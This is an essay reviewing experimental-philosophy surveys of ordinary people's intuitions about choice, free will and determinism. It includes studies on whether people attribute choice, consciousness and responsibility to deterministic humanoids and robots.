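Whether a chess program chooses its moves depends partly on what people mean by "choose", and both sides in the free will debate say that common sense supports them. Robert Kane wrote that "most ordinary people start out as natural incompatibilists", and Thomas Pink wrote that nobody believes in compatibilism until philosophers teach it to them. Susan Wolf thought that compatibilism accounts for all our intuitions about responsibility. Researchers have tried to check these claims by asking people.

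### Making a choice and having one

Some incompatibilists accept that Mara *made* a choice even if her action was determined, but deny that she *had* one. In *What kinds of alternative possibilities are required of the folk concept(s)*, Shepard and O'Grady (2016) ran four online experiments with Americans to test whether ordinary speakers make the same distinction.

They began by asking 60 people to define "making a choice" and "having a choice". Most definitions mentioned options (92 per cent for making a choice, 81 per cent for having one). For making a choice, 58 per cent mentioned evaluating the options and 30 per cent mentioned deciding or committing oneself. For having a choice, 55 per cent mentioned an ability and 28 per cent mentioned freedom. One participant defined making a choice as "assessing the available choices and then committing to a particular course of action", which is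 close to the choice process. Another wrote that having a choice means it is physically possible to do something else.

The next experiment tested whether people think a choice requires real options. In one story, a friend invites Stephanie on a camping trip, and she says that she will go. In one version the trip is already off, though neither of them knows it, so Stephanie can't go whatever she says, but both answers look open to her. Sixty people read eight such stories and rated, from 0 to 7, whether the character made a choice and whether she had one. The cancellation made no difference to the ratings for making a choice when she accepted, and only a small difference when she declined. It lowered the ratings for having a choice much more, although people still leaned towards saying that she had one. A smaller follow-up asked about the moment when she accepted, in case people had been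 thinking of a later time, and the result was the same.

In the third experiment, Stephanie knows that the trip is off, and this time ratings for making a choice fell sharply as well. People seem to think that making a choice depends mainly on which options the chooser believes she has, whereas having a choice also depends on which options she really has.

An incompatibilist can object that Stephanie was still free to *decide* either way, even if she couldn't act on the decision. The last experiment therefore used a Frankfurt case. Jones is in a polling booth, and Black has secretly put a chip in his brain that will make him vote for Mayor Smith if he is about to decide not to. In one version, Jones decides to vote for Smith by himself and the chip does nothing. In the other, he is about to decide against Smith, and the chip makes him vote for Smith.

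| Story | Did the character make a choice? | Did the character have a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The option is closed, and she doesn't know | yes | leaning towards yes |
| The option is closed, she knows, and she accepts anyway | undecided | undecided |
| The chip is ready but does nothing | yes, almost at the top of the scale | leaning towards yes |
| The chip changes the decision | no | undecided |

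This supports McCarthy's claim that the choice process is enough for choice, at least in the sense of making a choice. People say a character made a choice if she considered options she thought were open and settled on one, even if she was wrong about which were open. The chip case doesn't count against McCarthy's claim, because when the chip takes over, Jones's own comparison no longer settles how he votes, so McCarthy would also deny that Jones chose Smith.

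But having a choice takes more than going through the process of choosing, and it seems to matter for blame. Shepard and O'Grady cite a study in which people blamed a student more for bad grades if he had chosen to live in a noisy dormitory than if he had no choice. They also cite John Turri's finding that when an outcome is bad or neutral, people's judgments about choice depend on whether there were real alternatives, but when the outcome is good, they do not. Wolf's theory has a similar asymmetry between blame and praise.

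An important limit of the experiments is that none of the stories described a deterministic world. Nothing in the distant past guaranteed that Jones would favour Smith, and Jones could at least have begun to turn against him. Someone who thinks only determinism threatens choice can therefore accept all four results.

### Blame in a determined world

In 2005 Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner described determined worlds to students without using the word "determinism", which many people take to mean the opposite of free will. One of their stories closely resembles Mara's. In a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values, the twins Fred and Barney grow up in different families, one selfish and one kind. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000 and thinks about what to do. Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it. Most participants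 (76 per cent) judged that each twin acted of his own free will. Smaller majorities thought Fred deserved blame (60 per cent) and Barney praise (64 per cent). In another story, before a man called Jeremy is born, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature that he will rob a bank. Again 76 per cent thought he acted of his own free will, and 83 per cent thought he was to blame.

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got the opposite result in 2007 by asking a more general question. They described Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything, and Universe B, in which earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Nearly all participants thought our universe is like B. When asked whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent said no. Other participants read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife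 and children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said Bill was fully morally responsible.

One explanation is that horror at what Bill did distorts people's judgment. Nichols and Knobe tested this by comparing a rapist with a tax cheat, both in Universe A. About 64 per cent thought the rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23 per cent thought the tax cheat could be. One reply is that the emotional response helps us to see who is responsible, as P. F. Strawson's account would suggest. A later meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Florian Cova found that emotion has only a small effect on these judgments, so it probably can't explain the whole difference between the abstract and concrete answers.

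### What people take determinism to mean

Nahmias and Dylan Murray suspected that many of the people who denied free will in Universe A had misunderstood that universe. They reused the earlier descriptions and added questions about whether an agent's decisions, wants and beliefs affect what he does. Many participants answered that they have no effect. On this reading, Bill's decision has no effect on the fire. Murray and Nahmias called the mistake *bypassing*, because people imagine that causes go around the agent's deliberation instead of through it. Chrysippus found a similar mistake in the idle argument.

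*Freedom and Chance* (Carstensen, 2021) reports results suggesting that bypassing accounted for about 80 per cent of the apparently incompatibilist answers. Bypassing was more common in the abstract questions than in the concrete ones, and more common with Nichols and Knobe's descriptions than with those of Nahmias and his colleagues. That could explain why the two teams got opposite results. Fred keeps the money after deliberating and because of his values, so it is hard to think that his deliberation has no effect. Describing Universe B as one where human decisions are an exception may encourage people to think that decisions in Universe A have no effect.

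However, people who say that Bill's decisions have "no effect" may not mean it literally. Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom suggested that such people accept that the decision is one of the causes of what happens, but don't think it ultimately makes the difference. In their study, most of the apparent bypassers agreed with a statement of this view. If that is what they meant, they understood determinism correctly and were expressing the incompatibilist's worry about sourcehood.

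People also make the opposite mistake, known as *intrusion*, of reading indeterminism into a story about a determined world. Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked participants who had read about a determined agent whether there was a slight chance that he would act differently. Those who said yes had made this mistake, and they were more likely to say he had free will. Much of the evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists may therefore come from people who weren't imagining a determined world.

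Carstensen tried to remove both kinds of mistake. In his first experiment, 158 people without a philosophy degree each read about two universes. In the determined one, a man called Louis decides to have French fries, and would decide the same every time if we turned time back to the moment before. In the other universe, earlier events either don't completely cause what happens or only make it probable. Participants said whether free will was possible in each universe, then answered comprehension questions. Almost half answered as if beliefs and desires don't cause people's decisions in the determined universe, although they had read that they do. In the second experiment, 132 people read shorter descriptions that began with the statement that people in this world are not puppets. The table gives the share who thought free will possible in each kind of universe.

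| Experiment | Participants | Determined | Not completely caused | Matter of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | all | 32% | 89% | 62% |
| First | only those who understood | 42% | 89% | 91% |
| Second | all | 40% | 87% | 67% |
| Second | only those who understood | 34% | 89% | 62% |

So most of the people who passed the test thought that determinism rules out free will. Carstensen concludes that the ordinary idea of free will is incompatibilist but not hard incompatibilist, because most people think that chance leaves room for free will. He argues that if his test wrongly excluded people of the kind that Björnsson and Pereboom described, the true proportion of incompatibilists is even higher.

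This is the best evidence so far for the incompatibilist reading of common sense, but it depends on a minority of the participants. Only 50 of the 158 understood the determined universe in the first experiment, and 58 of the 132 did in the second. Carstensen's most detailed figure, that 64.5 per cent were incompatibilists, comes from the 31 people in the first experiment who understood both universes they read about. People who understood may differ from those who didn't.

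The test also favours incompatibilists. In the second experiment, Carstensen asked whether a man who had decided to marry his girlfriend could have made a different decision, and counted anyone who said yes of the determined world as having misunderstood. David Lewis, who understood determinism, would have said yes. Christian List would have failed too, because he holds that a person can have more than one option at the level of the mind even if the physical world is determined. The test in the first experiment was fairer to compatibilists because it accepted the answer that the agent would have acted differently only if his beliefs and desires had been different, though it would still have excluded List.

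### What people say free will is

People can explain what free will means to them without understanding determinism. In 2010, Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked 180 American undergraduates to do so in a few lines. Choice was mentioned by 65 per cent, doing what one wants by 33 per cent, and freedom from internal or external constraints by 29 per cent. The students didn't mention souls or uncaused causes. In a second study, Monroe and Malle showed students neuroscientists' claim that free will is an illusion, and 74 per cent were unconvinced. Their most common reply was that people can choose.

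*Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviews 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants. Lam and Yeung conclude that ordinary people's idea of free will centres on being able to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraint. They found no reliable evidence that people think free will requires indeterminism. In one study of 44 students, 86 per cent credited a person with free will when a brain-reading device had only predicted his choice, against 23 per cent when the device had manipulated it. So people seem to agree with Rovelli and Kapitan that someone whose choices are predictable can still choose.

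The review has less bearing on compatibilism than it seems to, because Lam and Yeung left out studies by experimental philosophers, including most of those designed to test whether people think free will is compatible with determinism. Their search also ended in October 2020, and most of the participants were Americans.

Inferring compatibilism from what people say raises a further problem. Monroe and Malle took the students' talk of choice to refer to a psychological capacity, with no assumptions about whether the future is open. But as Shepard and O'Grady point out, the students might have meant making a choice or having one, and having one seems to depend partly on whether the alternatives are real. Someone who never mentions open futures may also take them for granted, as we'd expect if nearly everyone thinks our universe is like Universe B.

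### Machines that make up their minds

In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) asked people about a humanoid that behaves almost exactly like a human being. In one version, its internal mechanisms are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. In another, they are not, so the same inputs can produce different behaviour. The first experiment had 151 participants and included other versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed much less that the deterministic machine was conscious (2.54 against 4.17). The results were similar in a second experiment, where they asked only about seeing colours and feeling emotions, and not about conscious decisions.

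A third experiment added further questions. These are the average ratings from the 152 people who read about a determined or undetermined machine:

| Statement about the humanoids | Determined | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| They have a conscious mental life | 3.08 | 3.71 |
| Their wants and beliefs explain what they do | 2.54 | 3.66 |
| They often deliberate and make choices | 2.33 | 4.06 |
| They have free will | 1.96 | 3.38 |
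| They are morally responsible for what they do | 2.23 | 3.50 |

The largest difference concerned deliberation and choice, which counts against the idea that ordinary people share McCarthy's view. A machine can compare options even if the same inputs would always produce the same result, but people treated determinism as a reason to doubt that the machine deliberates at all. Perhaps they pictured something crude that repeats itself, which would be a form of bypassing. Björnsson and Shepherd's analysis suggests that determinism lowered the ratings for consciousness indirectly, by making people doubt that the machine had features such as free will, deliberate choice or moral knowledge. A similar story, in which scientists could predict and control the machine, had no significant effect on those ratings.

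Joshua Shepherd told people about Sal, a humanoid robot who finds a wallet. Whether Sal kept or returned it, people tended to think that he acted freely and responsibly if he was conscious, and not if he wasn't. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall later looked for the reason in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* In their first study, 324 students read about robots or humans who behaved in exactly the same ways, such as hesitating between two boxes of cereal in a shop. The students attributed much less free will and responsibility to the robots. It made no difference whether the robots learned from experience or had all their knowledge programmed in from the start.

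In the second study, 278 students read about robots that either had conscious experiences or merely appeared to have them. The conscious robots got slightly higher ratings for free will, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, but no higher ratings for responsibility. Nahmias and colleagues found that the effect on free will came mainly through emotions, including guilt and pride. They propose that a free agent must be able to care about what happens, and that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. The students' answers give some support to this proposal, which resembles Kevin Mitchell's point about having a stake in the outcome. But the students thought the robots without experiences were just as capable of reasoning and reflecting as the conscious ones. Experience therefore seems to affect whether people think a machine has free will more than whether they think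 it can weigh its options.

A survey of a much more varied group had a similar result. Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, asked 886 people from over 100 countries to imagine that scientists had made a copy of them, either an android with a simulated brain or a molecule-by-molecule duplicate. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.97 that the copy would make choices and 4.48 that it would have free will. The difference is modest, but it suggests that some people apply "choice" more readily than "free will", as the Blums do.

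### What a survey can settle

Most professional philosophers favour compatibilism, and the share who do was almost the same in the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers Surveys. If Carstensen is right, ordinary people lean the other way. Perhaps philosophers have thought the matter through and seen that determinism threatens less than it appears to. Or perhaps, as Pink suspects, their training has led them to abandon common sense. The survey results fit both explanations, and philosophers who find compatibilism hopeless may also be less likely to spend their careers on it.

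It is also unclear whether ordinary people have a settled opinion. Lam and Yeung describe a study by David Wisniewski and colleagues of 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore. In the American sample, 86 per cent accepted both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will, as did 92 per cent of the Singaporean sample. People who agree with whichever definition they are shown could easily give one answer to Nahmias's question about Fred and another to Nichols and Knobe's question about Universe A.

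A survey can settle a dispute about what a word means. If McCarthy says that a determined agent makes choices and someone replies that this isn't what "making a choice" means in English, Shepard and O'Grady's results are good evidence for McCarthy. Surveys can also test whether people share the intuition behind an argument, such as Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum.

Surveys can't settle what follows once we have agreed on what the words mean. If most people think free will requires an open future, it may be that nobody has free will, or that people can deserve blame without it. Even if nine out of ten people thought that Mara deserved to suffer for keeping the wallet, that wouldn't make it fair to hurt her. The questions in these studies are also too broad for the dispute between compatibilists and sceptics. Someone who says that Bill is "fully morally responsible" might mean basic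 desert or only answerability. It would be more useful to ask whether the all-knowing judge in the sceptics' thought experiment may treat Bill worse because of what he did.
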